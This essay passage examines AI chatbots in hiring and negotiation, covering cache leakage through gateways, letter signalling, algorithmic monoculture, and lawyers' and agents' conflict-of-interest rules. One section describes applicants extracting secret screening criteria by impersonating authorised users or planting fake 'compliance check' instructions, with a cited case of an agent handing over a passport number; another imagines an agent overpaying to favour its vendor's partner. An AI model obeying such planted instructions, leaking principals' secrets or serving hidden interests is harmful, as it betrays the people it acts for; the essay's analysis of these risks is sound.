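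*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025 and found no sharing between customers who had their own accounts with the provider. But many developers reach these providers through a gateway, a company that forwards its customers' requests, and *CacheProbe* found the same problem between customers of the gateway OpenRouter. OpenRouter sent their requests under its own account, so the providers treated them all as one customer.

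When customers used OpenRouter, one customer's requests matched text cached from another's in every reported case at Groq and in 4.8% of requests at OpenAI. Fireworks did not report cache use, but its response times were strong evidence of sharing. The sharing stopped when customers supplied their own account credentials for the provider. OpenRouter may have changed its arrangements since these tests.

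A vendor that serves both job seekers and employers could recreate this problem by running both products through one account. The provider would keep the vendor's cache separate from other companies' caches but would not separate the two products from each other.

An attacker could learn only a limited amount, because the cache only matches text from the first word onwards. A screening request usually begins with the instructions and criteria, which are the same for every candidate, followed by the résumé. Someone who guessed the opening correctly could confirm part of the employer's criteria. To confirm something in Ruth's résumé, the attacker would first need the exact text of everything before it. Both studies used text the researchers had made up to show that customers shared caches, and both describe recovering a stranger's prompt as a possibility.

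### Getting an assistant to reveal the criteria

An applicant could also ask for the evaluator's criteria if the assistant that has them also talks to applicants, as a recruitment chatbot does when it answers questions about a post and conducts a first interview. The requirements are advertised, but the pass mark and the weight of each criterion are usually secret. An applicant who learned them would know which changes to a résumé are worth making and when to stop revising.

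If the assistant refuses, the applicant can pose as someone with permission, as some of the simulated users did in the tests by Yang, Zhu and colleagues. The applicant can also disguise an instruction as something official. Liu tested disguised instructions by having the counterparty insert commands into its messages. Agents obeyed them in 5% to 57% of the negotiations where they appeared, depending on the model. In one case, the counterparty used a fake "compliance check" to request a customer's passport number and address, and the agent supplied both.

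Those agents were guarding consumers' secrets, so the rates may not apply to an employer's chatbot guarding a pass mark. But the rates do show that telling an agent to keep a secret is weak protection when the other side can write to it directly. In Ruth's original application, the scoring model reads her résumé but replies only to the company, so an instruction hidden in the résumé might raise her score but couldn't get her the criteria.

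## What happens to the whole pool of applicants

Ruth is one of three hundred applicants to the haulage company, and others have chatbots too. If most of them use one, the company may learn less from their letters about who can do the job, even if the screening model has no self-preference and nothing leaks. And if many employers screen with the same model, an applicant it underrates will face the same mistake at each of them. Both problems also affect applicants who write their letters without a chatbot.

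### What a good letter tells an employer

Economists call a cover letter a signal if strong candidates find it easier to write a good one than weak candidates do. Under signaling theory, which Michael Spence introduced in 1973, the employer learns something about the candidate from the letter's quality, even if the letter contains no useful facts.

Suppose 100 of 200 candidates are strong. Before AI, 80% of the strong candidates and 30% of the weak ones write a good letter. The employer receives 110 good letters, 80 of them from strong candidates, so a good letter means a 73% chance of a strong candidate. With AI, the rates rise to 95% and 90%. The employer now receives 185 good letters, 95 of them from strong candidates, and the chance falls to 51%, hardly better than picking at random. When half the candidates are strong,

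*P*(strong | good letter) = *g* / (*g* + *h*)

where *g* is the share of strong candidates who write a good letter and *h* is the share of weak ones. The chance falls whenever AI raises *h* by a larger proportion than *g*. A poor letter is still a bad sign, but only 15 of the 200 candidates now write one, so rejecting them barely shortens the list.

This loss doesn't require a shared system, or even an AI judge. The employer in the example could be reading every letter by hand.

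### Evidence from a freelance platform

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where workers apply for short jobs by submitting a price and a brief letter. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They had an LLM score letters from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely each one addressed the particular job. Near-copies of a worker's other letters got no credit for tailoring. They also measured how long workers took to apply after opening a job post, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT's release.

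Before ChatGPT, a letter one standard deviation better improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting their price by $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Workers who spent more time on an application wrote better letters and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. By the spring and summer of 2024, a letter one standard deviation better was worth only $15, and its score no longer predicted a five-star finish. Letters from the platform's own AI writing tool averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for letters before ChatGPT. Letter scores were more spread out than before, but the differences no longer reliably reflected effort.

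Galdin and Silbert estimated who gains and loses by fitting an economic model to the market before ChatGPT and simulating the same market without informative letters. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to have higher costs, so they couldn't easily compete on price, and visible characteristics such as reputation and country explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers as a group lost almost nothing, because they paid less for the weaker workers they hired.

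The 19% and 14% come from a simulation, not from observed changes in hiring. The model estimates ability from workers' prices and effort, and it assumes that letters have become worthless, whereas employers in 2024 still gave them some weight.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what happened when the same platform introduced the writing tool in April 2023. The correlation between a letter's tailoring and a callback (a private message from the employer) fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, since employers couldn't tell which letters had used it. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores instead, which probably favours established workers over newcomers. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion. But their data end five months after the launch, and different workers could have got the jobs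 even though the totals didn't change.

Freelancer.com ranks applicants mainly by reputation and past performance, not by their letters, and employers make the final choice. This means that no model was both writing and judging the letters when they lost much of their value.

### Résumé help that did not disappoint employers

Writing help doesn't always destroy information. In a field experiment by van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), later published as *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, an online labour market randomly offered half of 480,948 new jobseekers a tool that marked errors and suggested corrections in their profiles, which serve as résumés on the platform. The tool reduced several kinds of error, and the weakest spellers improved most.

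Among jobseekers with approved profiles, about 3.1% of those without the tool and 3.3% of those with it were hired in their first month, an increase of 8% (95% confidence interval 3% to 13%). Jobseekers with the tool did not send more applications or ask for different wages, so the increase most likely came from how employers responded to the better writing.

If the tool had disguised weak workers, the employers who hired them should have given lower ratings. Employers' private ratings averaged 8.84 out of ten for both groups. But only about seven in every 100 hires in the group with the tool were extra hires due to the tool (0.08/1.08), so their ratings had little effect on the average. The paper's introduction suggests that the study could probably have detected a difference if the extra hires were 0.2 standard deviations worse. By the paper's own figures, such a difference would lower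 the group's average by only about 0.03 points, roughly half the standard error. A later calculation in the paper supports the weaker conclusion that the extra hires were unlikely to be a full standard deviation, or 2.3 points, worse. The experiment is therefore good evidence only against a large drop in quality.

### When help clarifies and when it conceals

Van Inwegen and colleagues explain their result with a model in which writing well is no easier for strong workers than for weak ones. A strong worker who makes the effort can produce a résumé that proves their ability, but a weak worker can't, however much effort they make, because they lack the experience to describe. Making writing easier then lets more strong workers prove their ability.

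Suppose, in the earlier example, that help raises the share of strong candidates with a good letter from 80% to 95%, while the share of weak ones stays at 30%. A candidate with a good letter now has a 76% chance of being strong, up from 73%, and one with a poor letter has a 7% chance, down from 22%. Help makes letters more informative when it lets candidates describe real differences better, but less informative when the employer was relying on the skill or effort that the writing used to take.

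The two platforms' results fit this distinction. The 2021 tool corrected what a worker had already written in a profile meant for every job. The Freelancer.com tool wrote a new letter for each job, so a worker could appear to have read the post carefully without doing so. Van Inwegen and colleagues expected more capable writing technology to "ruin" writing as a signal.

A chatbot can both reveal and hide relevant information in the same application. When it moved Ruth's payroll experience to the top, it helped the haulage company find a relevant fact. If it also wrote a warm paragraph about why she wants to work in haulage, it would hide whether she had thought about it at all. For a writing job, even correcting an applicant's spelling could hide something the employer needs to know.

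### When many employers use the same model

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In hiring, it requires only that employers use the same algorithm as each other, not that applicants use it too, so it could hurt Ruth even if she had never used a chatbot.

Suppose ten employers each shortlist 20% of their applicants for interviews, and the same people apply to all ten. If the employers judge independently and the applicants are equally good, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If all ten use one model with the same criteria and no random variation, they interview the same 20% of applicants and reject the other 80% everywhere. Applicants average two interviews each in both cases.

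*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) reports real outcomes for people who applied to several employers that used screening models from the vendor pymetrics. Some companies used the same model, so an applicant rejected by one was automatically rejected by the others. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten. That figure proves little by itself, since ten independent employers that each rejected about 72% of applicants would produce nearly the same result. But the study also found that the whole pattern of outcomes differed systematically from what independent decisions would produce.

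The overlap might be smaller with LLMs, because employers write different criteria and a model's scores vary from run to run. But buying from different vendors may not reduce it much, since Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies make many of the same mistakes about résumés. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports that biases shared across LLMs make some groups more likely than others to be rejected everywhere.

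When applicants use the same AI model that employers screen with, they can tune their résumés to it. Tuning helps them more if most employers use that model, because a tuned résumé will score higher at all of them.

### Why a more accurate model can lead to worse hiring

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that companies can make worse hires when they use the same algorithm, so an employer that accepts some unfairness to individuals in return for better hires may not get them. In their model, two companies hire one person each from the same pool, in random order. Each company chooses between its own recruiter's ranking and a more accurate ranking that an algorithm supplies to both.

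Suppose the pool contains one outstanding bookkeeper. A recruiter recognises her 60% of the time and the algorithm 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A recruiter or algorithm that fails to recognise her ranks her too low to hire.

| How the two companies choose | Each company's chance of hiring her | Chance that one of them hires her |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own recruiters | 42% | 84% |
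| One uses the algorithm, one its own recruiter | 56% with the algorithm, 36% with the recruiter | 92% |
| Both use the algorithm | 40% | 80% |

Each company does better with the algorithm whether the other company doesn't use it (56% against 42%) or does (40% against 36%). So both adopt it, and both end up worse off than if neither had. When the companies use separate recruiters, the second can find the bookkeeper after the first has missed her, but when they share a ranking, the second company takes the next name on a list that ranked her too low.

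Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly mild conditions, however accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that has this effect. A much better algorithm would still help. If it recognised the bookkeeper 90% of the time, two companies sharing it would do better than they would with two recruiters.

The loss in the example is small, and later theory suggests that such losses usually are. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the option to share an algorithm can do only modest harm overall if companies choose rationally whether to adopt it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a related model and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. These results concern the total value of the hires, so they do not rule out harm to an applicant whom every employer rejects.

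### When employers compete for the same candidates

Companies can waste interviews even when the ranking they share is accurate. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) models companies that all see the same score for each applicant, which is the applicant's chance of passing an interview. An applicant with several offers picks one at random, so the other companies that made offers have each spent an interview without making a hire.

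In one of their cases, two companies can each interview 20% of the applicants, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Suppose there are 100 applicants, and anyone who passes one company's interview would also pass the other's. If both companies interview the top 20, whose average score is 0.9, they hire 18 people between them. If they instead divide the top 40, whose average score is 0.8, they hire 32.

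When two companies interview the same applicant, who is certain to pass, each can expect half a hire. A company can expect 0.6 of a hire from an applicant who has a 0.6 chance of passing and no other interview, so neither company would want to go back to competing for the same applicant. When each company can interview only a very small share of the applicants, choosing different ones raises total hires almost in proportion to the number of companies.

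To spread out, though, companies need to know whom their competitors are interviewing. Baek and colleagues show that a company might need hundreds of past cases to learn this from its own records, and they conclude that the hiring platform would have to tell it. Their model probably overstates the waste, because it gives companies only one round of interviews, whereas the haulage company could call the next bookkeeper on its list. The model also counts every hire as equally valuable, which makes it easier for a company to pass over the top candidates.

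Like the other effects of monoculture, this crowding requires employers to share a ranking with one another but not with the applicants.

### Unequal access to AI

In the signalling example, 90% of weak candidates with AI write a good letter, compared with 80% of strong candidates without it. An employer who trusts letters would therefore favour a weak candidate with AI over a strong one without. Any good writing model can put strong candidates without AI at this disadvantage, whatever the employer uses.

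The tool that Cui and colleagues studied was available only to workers on membership plans costing at least $8.95 a month. Access made workers' letters more tailored, especially for those who had tailored theirs least before, so the tool narrowed the gap between good and poor writers among those who paid. Access also seemed to raise the chance of a callback by 5.2%, though that estimate did not hold up well under further checks. Workers who didn't pay had no such help, and employers gave less weight to the letters these workers had tailored by hand.

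A shared system gives a further advantage to applicants who can test drafts on the employer's own model. If that model is expensive, the advantage goes to those who can afford it. If the employer keeps the model's identity secret, the advantage goes to those who learn it from someone inside the company or can pay to test drafts on several likely models. If the model is cheap and its identity is widely known, nobody has privileged access, although applicants who don't use AI still fall behind.

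When AI agents negotiate for people, those with weaker agents may not realise they are losing out. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees, each of whom had a budget of $100. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Participants carried out the deals from only one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

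For the same item, sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more on average than those represented by Haiku, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer each time. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as about equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was neutral. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, which could easily be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively did not significantly change prices.

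The participants were volunteers from one company trading cheap goods with colleagues, so the size of the gap may be different for salaries. The cause is clearer, because Anthropic assigned the models at random. One developer supplied both sides, but each agent represented only one person, and the disadvantage came from the difference in model quality. If Ruth bargained over her salary through a free agent while the haulage company paid for a better one, she could accept a lower offer and still think it fair. Giving both sides the same model would remove that particular disadvantage.

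## The lawyer's rule against acting for both sides

In Anthropic's market, every person had a separate agent. Suppose instead that Ruth and the haulage company hire the same lawyer to negotiate her salary as finance manager, and each side again confides its salary limit. The legal profession's rules would almost certainly forbid the lawyer from acting for both.

A lawyer owes each client duties of loyalty, confidentiality and candour. The lawyer must put the client's interests ahead of the lawyer's own and everyone else's, keep the client's secrets, and tell the client whatever the lawyer knows that bears on the client's decisions.

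A lawyer can fulfil all three duties when acting only for Ruth, but not when acting for both sides. The company's limit is the fact Ruth would most like to know. The lawyer's duty of candour to her requires disclosing it, but the duty of confidence to the company forbids that, so one client has a complaint either way. Even if neither client had secrets, the lawyer's loyalty would be divided.

### A secret the other client needed to know

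The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, ruled on such a conflict in Hilton v Barker Booth & Eastwood (2005). Getzler (2006) recounts in *Fiduciary Duty* that a firm of solicitors acted for both sides of a land sale. The firm knew the buyer had fraud convictions because it had represented the buyer at the trial, but it did not tell the seller, a long-standing client named Hilton. According to the Law Gazette, the firm also had its own stake in the sale because it had advanced the buyer's deposit.

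The Court of Appeal had excused the firm by reading an exception into its contract with Hilton for facts the firm had to keep secret for another client. The House of Lords rejected the exception and held the firm liable for breaking its duty to Hilton. CMS's *Potential pitfalls in acting for both sides* explains that a firm that takes on irreconcilable duties can't use its duty to one client as a defence against the other.

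### When clients can consent

The American Bar Association (ABA) writes model rules of conduct, which US states adopt with their own changes. Under the ABA's *Rule 1.7*, a lawyer has a conflict between current clients if representing one is directly adverse to another. A lawyer also has a conflict if there is a significant risk that duties to someone else, or the lawyer's own interests, will materially limit the work for a client. Ruth's lawyer would have a conflict on both grounds.

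The lawyer may still act if the case meets four conditions:

1. The lawyer reasonably believes that they can represent each client competently and diligently.
2. No law prohibits the representation.
3. Neither client is making a claim against the other in the same lawsuit or other proceeding before a tribunal.
4. Each client gives informed consent, confirmed in writing.

Clients can't consent to having one lawyer on both sides of a lawsuit. According to the ABA's commentary, courts need each side to develop its case vigorously, and clients can't waive the courts' need. In *Joint Representation Ethics Lessons From Ga. Electors Case* (2023), the law firm HWG describes a lawyer who represented several of Georgia's disputed 2020 presidential electors together, with their consent. The firm finds it hard to see how any lawyer could diligently represent two clients when one accuses the other of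 a crime.

A salary negotiation isn't a lawsuit, so that ban doesn't apply to Ruth's lawyer. The reasonable-belief requirement probably rules out the arrangement anyway, because the lawyer would have to advise Ruth to hold out for more and the company to refuse. Consent is also hard to obtain properly. To understand the risk, Ruth may need to know something the company has told the lawyer in confidence. If the company won't let the lawyer reveal it, the lawyer can't properly ask Ruth to consent.

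### Joint clients and mediators

One lawyer can often serve people who want the same thing. The Tennessee Supreme Court's *Tenn. R. Sup. Ct. 1.7* describes a "candid and non-adversarial effort to accomplish a common objective", such as forming or changing a legal relationship. Two bookkeepers setting up a partnership could share a lawyer, for example. This avoids the bind because the clients largely give up secrecy from each other, and the lawyer normally tells each of them anything relevant that the other says. If they fall out, the lawyer usually has to withdraw.

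Under the ABA's Rule 2.4, a lawyer can act as a mediator, helping people settle a dispute without favoring a side or taking any of them as a client. The lawyer must tell anyone who doesn't have their own lawyer that the mediator isn't representing them. The mediator can hear the limit of what each side will accept and keep it secret, because neither side relies on the mediator for advice on how to beat the other.

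An AI system could act as a mediator or as an advocate. The GPT-4.1 agent that Yang and Nyarko tested was close to a mediator. It interviewed both parties to a finished deal and then proposed improvements. But an assistant that has told Ruth it will get her the best possible salary can't later excuse an even split by calling itself neutral.

### From one lawyer to the whole firm

If a conflict stops one lawyer from acting, Rule 1.10 generally stops everyone else in the firm too. Ruth and the haulage company therefore can't hire different partners in the same firm unless they give valid consent. The ABA's version lets a firm screen off a newly hired lawyer who brings a conflict from a previous firm, but not use a similar screen to represent two current clients against each other.

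Under this rule, public defenders in New Hampshire had to turn away one of two clients with conflicting interests even when the clients' lawyers worked in different offices and would probably never have known about each other. The New Hampshire Judicial Branch's *Rule 1.7* links the practice to many withdrawals, a backlog in the courts and delays for clients. The state later added an exception so that the defenders could take part in a new system of arraignments, the hearings at which courts first present charges.

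Firms have argued that it should be enough to set up an information barrier, meaning rules and technical limits that keep one side's secrets from the people serving the other. The leading English case on this question is the House of Lords' *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* (1998), usually cited as Bolkiah v KPMG (1999). From 1996 to 1998, the accountants KPMG helped Prince Jefri, a brother of the Sultan of Brunei, with a private lawsuit. The work was close enough to a solicitor's that the judges held the firm to the same duties. Some 168 KPMG staff worked for the prince, and the firm learned what he owned, where it was and how he held it. About two months after the work ended, Brunei's state investment agency hired KPMG to trace money missing from its funds, an inquiry that set the agency's interests against the prince's.

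KPMG did not tell the prince about the new project. It chose staff who said they had no confidential information about him, put the project's London team in a separate building, and used separate file servers. It also deleted its electronic records of the earlier work, and its solicitors interviewed everyone on the project.

The House of Lords ordered KPMG to stop. According to *Conflicts of Duty with former Client*, a summary of the case, the firm had to show there was no real risk of a leak, not even a small one. It couldn't, because it had improvised the barrier within one department, where large and changing teams were used to working together. CMS Law-Now's *House of Lords rule on the inadequacy of Chinese Walls* (1999) reports that Lord Millett, who gave the main opinion, contrasted this with the permanent barriers expected in financial services.

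Prince Jefri was a former client, so the case concerned his confidential information. Lord Millett said that when a firm acts for two current clients with opposite interests, its disqualification "has nothing to do with the confidentiality of client information". The firm is disqualified because its loyalty is divided, and it can act for both clients only if they consent. A perfect information barrier would keep Ruth's limit from the lawyers acting for the company, but the firm's loyalty would still be divided between her and the company.

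Three months later, in *Young and Irby v. Rhodes and Attwood* (1999), the High Court accepted a barrier between staff. The accountants Robson Rhodes had been helping 659 members of a Lloyd's insurance syndicate to sue another firm, Pannell Kerr Forster, and then planned to merge with it. Only a handful of staff knew the members' secrets. The judge allowed the merger on condition that, until the lawsuits ended, those staff worked in separate premises from anyone involved on the other side and had no professional contact with them.

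The barrier protected the members' secrets, but they still lost their experts. Robson Rhodes had broken its contract by refusing to keep helping them. The judge would not order the firm to continue, partly because the members could no longer trust the accountants to attack the honesty of their future partners.

### The general rule for agents

The Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), a summary of US common law that courts often follow, covers agents in general, including lawyers. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) sets out the Restatement's main duties. An agent must act loyally for the principal in everything connected with the relationship (section 8.01) and may not support an adverse party in a connected transaction (8.03). The agent may not use the principal's confidential information for itself or others (8.05), and must make a reasonable effort to tell the principal facts the principal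 would want to know (8.11).

Section 8.06 allows a principal to consent to conduct that would otherwise break the duty of loyalty. The agent must ask in good faith, disclose the material facts and deal fairly. The consent must cover either a specific transaction or a type of transaction that the principal could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. An agent who acts for both parties must also tell each party that it acts for the other, and disclose any other facts that would affect that party's judgment, unless the party already knows them or has said it doesn't want to know them.

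Principals can therefore narrow an agent's duties in advance. Ruth and the company could each agree not to be told the other's limit, so that the agent could keep both limits secret without breaching its duty of candour. Mondaq's *Chinese Walls of the Mind* notes that courts have read a similar term into estate agents' contracts, allowing an agent to act for competing sellers and keep each one's information confidential.

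### What would count as the agent

Under section 1.04, only an individual, an organisation with legal capacity or a government body can be a principal or an agent. Software is none of these, so the rules apply to an AI model only by analogy, and the result depends on what is treated as the agent.

| What takes the agent's place | When Ruth and the company share it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An instance (one running conversation and the information in it) | Only if a single assistant hears both sides | No conflict in Ruth's original application |
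| The model | Whenever the same parameters serve both | A conflict in every evaluation where both sides use the same popular model |
| The vendor | Whenever both are its customers | A conflict for the whole company, as in a law firm |

The instance fits the lawyer's role best on questions of confidence and candour. The instance that rewrote Ruth's résumé had no access to the employer's criteria, so it had nothing to disclose to her or hide from her. Kolt points out that nobody has settled how to decide what an AI agent "knows" or should know. But it would be strange to say that Ruth's chatbot knows whatever any other copy of the model has been given.

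The lawyer's rule fits the model worst, because the model earns nothing from either side and has no obligations to them. Its copies make the same mistakes, but rules on conflicts of interest were never meant to address shared mistakes. Two lawyers who learned the same wrong doctrine from the same professor, for example, can still represent opposing clients.

Loyalty is mainly a question about the vendor, which earns the money, can be sued and can give the software instructions that the user never sees. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) imagine an AI agent told to buy an item for less than $500. It finds the item at $425 and at $450, and pays $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The user gets what they asked for and may never learn about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

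Even "the vendor" can mean several companies. *AI Agents are not ready* objects that agency law assumes one principal and one agent, while trainers, hosts, application developers and users jointly shape what an AI agent does. Ruth's original application involved two companies, the screening vendor and the developer of its underlying LLM.

### A law firm or a library

Lawyers on opposite sides of a case can use the same law library without anyone objecting. The library offers both the same books and doesn't advise either on how to win. An LLM developer is like a library in that it sells the same general service to everyone, but it is more like a law firm in that its model receives confidential information from users and gives advice based on it. Hagy, writing about litigation services, argues that lawyers' conflict-of-interest duties arguably extend to some data-analysis services, because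 these offer recommendations based on the data that clients supply, much as members of a legal team do.

The courts are suspicious of barriers because they assume, as Lord Millett said in a passage that the High Court quoted, that "unless special measures are taken, information moves within a firm". Colleagues talk, remember and change teams. With an LLM developer, it is more reasonable to assume that information does not move between two separate accounts by default. The case for treating the whole company as one agent is therefore weaker for a developer than for a law firm, at least as far as secrets are concerned.

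Rule 1.10 would also be unworkable if applied literally. If the haulage company's 300 applicants used ChatGPT at the 44% rate found among US adults, about 130 of them would be OpenAI's clients. OpenAI could not then score applications for that vacancy, or for almost any other, without consent from everyone involved.

The comparison with a law firm is much stronger for a vendor that sells résumé help to applicants and screening to the employer for the same vacancy, or for a platform that holds both sides' records. Such a vendor can find out who is dealing with whom, earns money from both sides, and may be able to favour one side.

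### Whether millions of users can consent

Clicking to accept a vendor's terms of service falls well short of the informed written consent that Rule 1.7 requires. Ruth might accept a sentence saying that the vendor also serves employers, but it wouldn't tell her that the haulage company was one of them or how that might harm her. Kolt warns that users may not know about an agent's possible conflicts of interest.

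Section 8.06 is more flexible because it lets a principal consent to a type of transaction. Under it, a clear general notice might be enough for Ruth's original application, where the developer sells the same service to everyone and has no stake in who gets the job.

A general notice would not be enough for an agent that negotiates for both sides. The vendor of such an agent knows who both parties are, so it can tell each about the other before either reveals a negotiating limit. This makes specific consent most practical in the cases that most need it. Ruth must also be able to refuse. If the company accepts applications only through the platform, she can refuse only by giving up her chance at the job.

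Even if Ruth and the company both agreed to share a system, the other 299 applicants would not have agreed to it, and they would lose out if it favoured Ruth. Representing both sides of a lawsuit is banned for a similar reason, because the court also depends on a fair contest. In peer review, the readers who rely on a journal's decisions are in a similar position.

### Proposals to apply agency law to AI

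Legal scholars disagree about how much of this law should apply to AI agents. Lee notes in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals* that many regard agency law as an intuitive framework, while many others are sceptical.

Kolt uses agency law to identify problems but doubts that its usual remedies will work. The law controls human agents through incentives, monitoring and penalties. A fine doesn't deter software as it deters a person, and people struggle to monitor decisions that are hard to interpret and made very quickly. Kolt therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure. He discusses a duty to tell users about facts that might create a conflict of interest and a duty not to disclose information against users' interests. He also raises the idea of presuming that an AI agent is disloyal until it can explain how its actions promote the user's interests.

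That presumption would suit Ruth's negotiation, where she can't see why the assistant recommended a particular salary. But an agent acting for both sides could hardly overcome it for both of them, because salary advice that helps one side hurts the other. An agent can also give a plausible explanation that isn't the real reason for its advice, so someone would have to test its behaviour as well as read its explanations.

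Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, reject applying agency law directly to AI agents. They use it to identify harms, then look for engineering that avoids them. One of their main tools is the API, which can check an agent's identity and permissions before other software acts on its request. They consider such controls arguably stronger than the law's discipline of human agents. This is persuasive for confidentiality, because an agent that has no access to the company's records can't reveal them, whereas a human colleague might do so in casual conversation.

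Access controls do much less for loyalty. The $450 purchase in the earlier example would pass every check, because the agent had permission to spend up to $500. Desai and Riedl accept that computer science has neglected loyalty and conflicts of interest, and they want developers to include both in alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as people intend. Huang and colleagues' work suggests that training can make an agent more loyal to one principal. But developers can't use training to work out whom an agent should favour when its two principals want opposite things.

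*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) goes furthest, proposing that chatbots act as fiduciaries, who must put another person's interests first, as a doctor or lawyer must. Erickson argues that a product designed to present itself as a trusted adviser should have an adviser's obligations. It would have to protect users' private information and disclose any conflict of interest that a reasonable person would think compromised it. It could decline to answer if a conflict was harmful enough.

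Critics can object that a chatbot is a tool, like a hammer, and that nobody expects loyalty from a tool. Erickson replies that a hammer doesn't give personal advice about most areas of life, and that the companies that design and deploy the chatbot can bear the duty. Critics can also object that such duties are impractical, but Erickson answers that law firms and medical offices could say the same, yet they manage. A third objection is that a fiduciary chatbot might override users' choices for their own good. Erickson would let it refuse egregious requests but otherwise have it warn and advise, and admits that the line is hard to draw.

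The problem is harder when the chatbot's maker also serves the other side. Erickson's examples of conflicts involve a platform's funders and a chatbot's owner, not two opposing users. If the developer were a fiduciary to both Ruth and a haulage company manager who used the same chatbot, the rule that Lord Millett described would apply, and disclosure alone would not be enough. If the duty covered only products that act like advisers, the developer would owe loyalty to Ruth but not to a company that bought plain scoring software. That would settle whose side the developer was on, but it would still need to disclose to Ruth the conflict created by its income from employers.

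Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* argues against designing a complete framework in advance, because nobody can foresee all the complications. It proposes updating agency law step by step instead. This would let the law respond to real disputes, but Ruth would have trouble starting one, because a disloyal recommendation may look like an ordinary low offer.

### What the law requires now

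Erickson says conversational AI currently has no fiduciary duty to its users. Vendors must still keep their contracts and obey data-protection law and bans on deceptive business practices. If a vendor promised Ruth that her salary limit would stay private and then sold it to employers, she could have a claim. Companies can also be responsible for what their software tells customers. Desai and Riedl cite Air Canada, which was held liable after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about a fare. But these general rules don't require a vendor to put Ruth's interests first or forbid it from serving the company she is bargaining with.

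Lawyers who use AI are still bound by their professional rules, and most official guidance for them focuses on confidentiality and competence. The Washington State Bar Association's *Advisory Opinion 202505* covers seven duties, including confidentiality, supervision and billing, but not conflicts of interest. FRB's *The Duty That Shall Not Be Named* observes that nearly every published opinion is written as if only the lawyer receiving the advice had an AI tool.

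Some of the guidance still matters when opponents use the same product. The Ohio Board of Professional Conduct warns that some tools may use information from one user's prompts to answer others, possibly including the opposing lawyer. The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 requires a client's informed consent before a lawyer enters confidential information into a tool that learns from it, according to Attorney AI Tools' *ABA Formal Opinion 512 Explained*. If opposing lawyers have separate accounts and contracts that rule out such learning, their position is much like that of two lawyers using the same library.

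A US court has also restricted AI use by both sides of a case, because of where their information might go rather than because they shared a vendor. In Morgan v. V2X, a Colorado employment lawsuit described in the JOLT Digest, the employer asked the court to keep confidential material out of AI tools unless the provider had agreed by contract not to train on it and to allow its deletion. The plaintiff, who had no lawyer, objected that this would deprive him of modern tools while the employer's lawyers kept their own. In March 2026, the court ordered both sides to stop uploading confidential information to consumer AI platforms. Although the order applied equally to both, it was likely to be a greater burden on the side that couldn't afford a business product.

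## Estate agents who act for buyer and seller

Estate agents often act for both sides of a negotiation, which lawyers can rarely do. In about 20% of North American home sales, the same firm represents the buyer and the seller, an arrangement called dual agency. Economists can study thousands of these sales, so there is much better evidence about dual agency than about AI systems that serve two sides.

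### How dual agency arises

A seller usually hires a listing agent to advertise the home, while the buyer's agent looks for suitable homes. Dual agency can begin when a buyer calls the number on a for-sale sign and the listing agent takes on the buyer as a client too. It can also arise when one agent's buyer wants a house that a colleague is selling, because their firm then has a client on each side. Fussell explains in *Dual Agency* that a firm's relationship with a client also determines its agents' relationship with that client.

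The Pennsylvania Association of Realtors' *Dual agency fraught with difficulty* points out that a law firm can check for conflicts when it accepts a client, but an estate agent can't predict them because nobody knows at the start which house a buyer will want. The developer of Ruth's chatbot is in a similar position, since it doesn't know where she will apply.

### What the commission rewards

Suppose Ruth is selling her house, and her agent charges 5% of the price. If another agent represents the buyer, the two agents get 2.5% each. If Ruth's agent also represents the buyer, that agent keeps the full 5%. These figures ignore the share that agents pay to their firms. Ruth receives two offers.

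| | Outside buyer offers $410,000 | Agent's own buyer offers $400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth receives, after commission | $389,500 | $380,000 |
| Ruth's agent receives | $10,250 | $20,000 |

If Ruth takes the lower offer, she loses $9,500 and her agent gains $9,750. Agents sometimes give a discount when they keep both halves of the commission. The Consumer Federation of America (2021) says a cut from 6% to 5% would not be surprising, though nobody has researched how large the discounts are. If Ruth's agent cut the commission by one percentage point, the agent would still earn $5,750 more from the lower offer, and Ruth would still lose $5,500.

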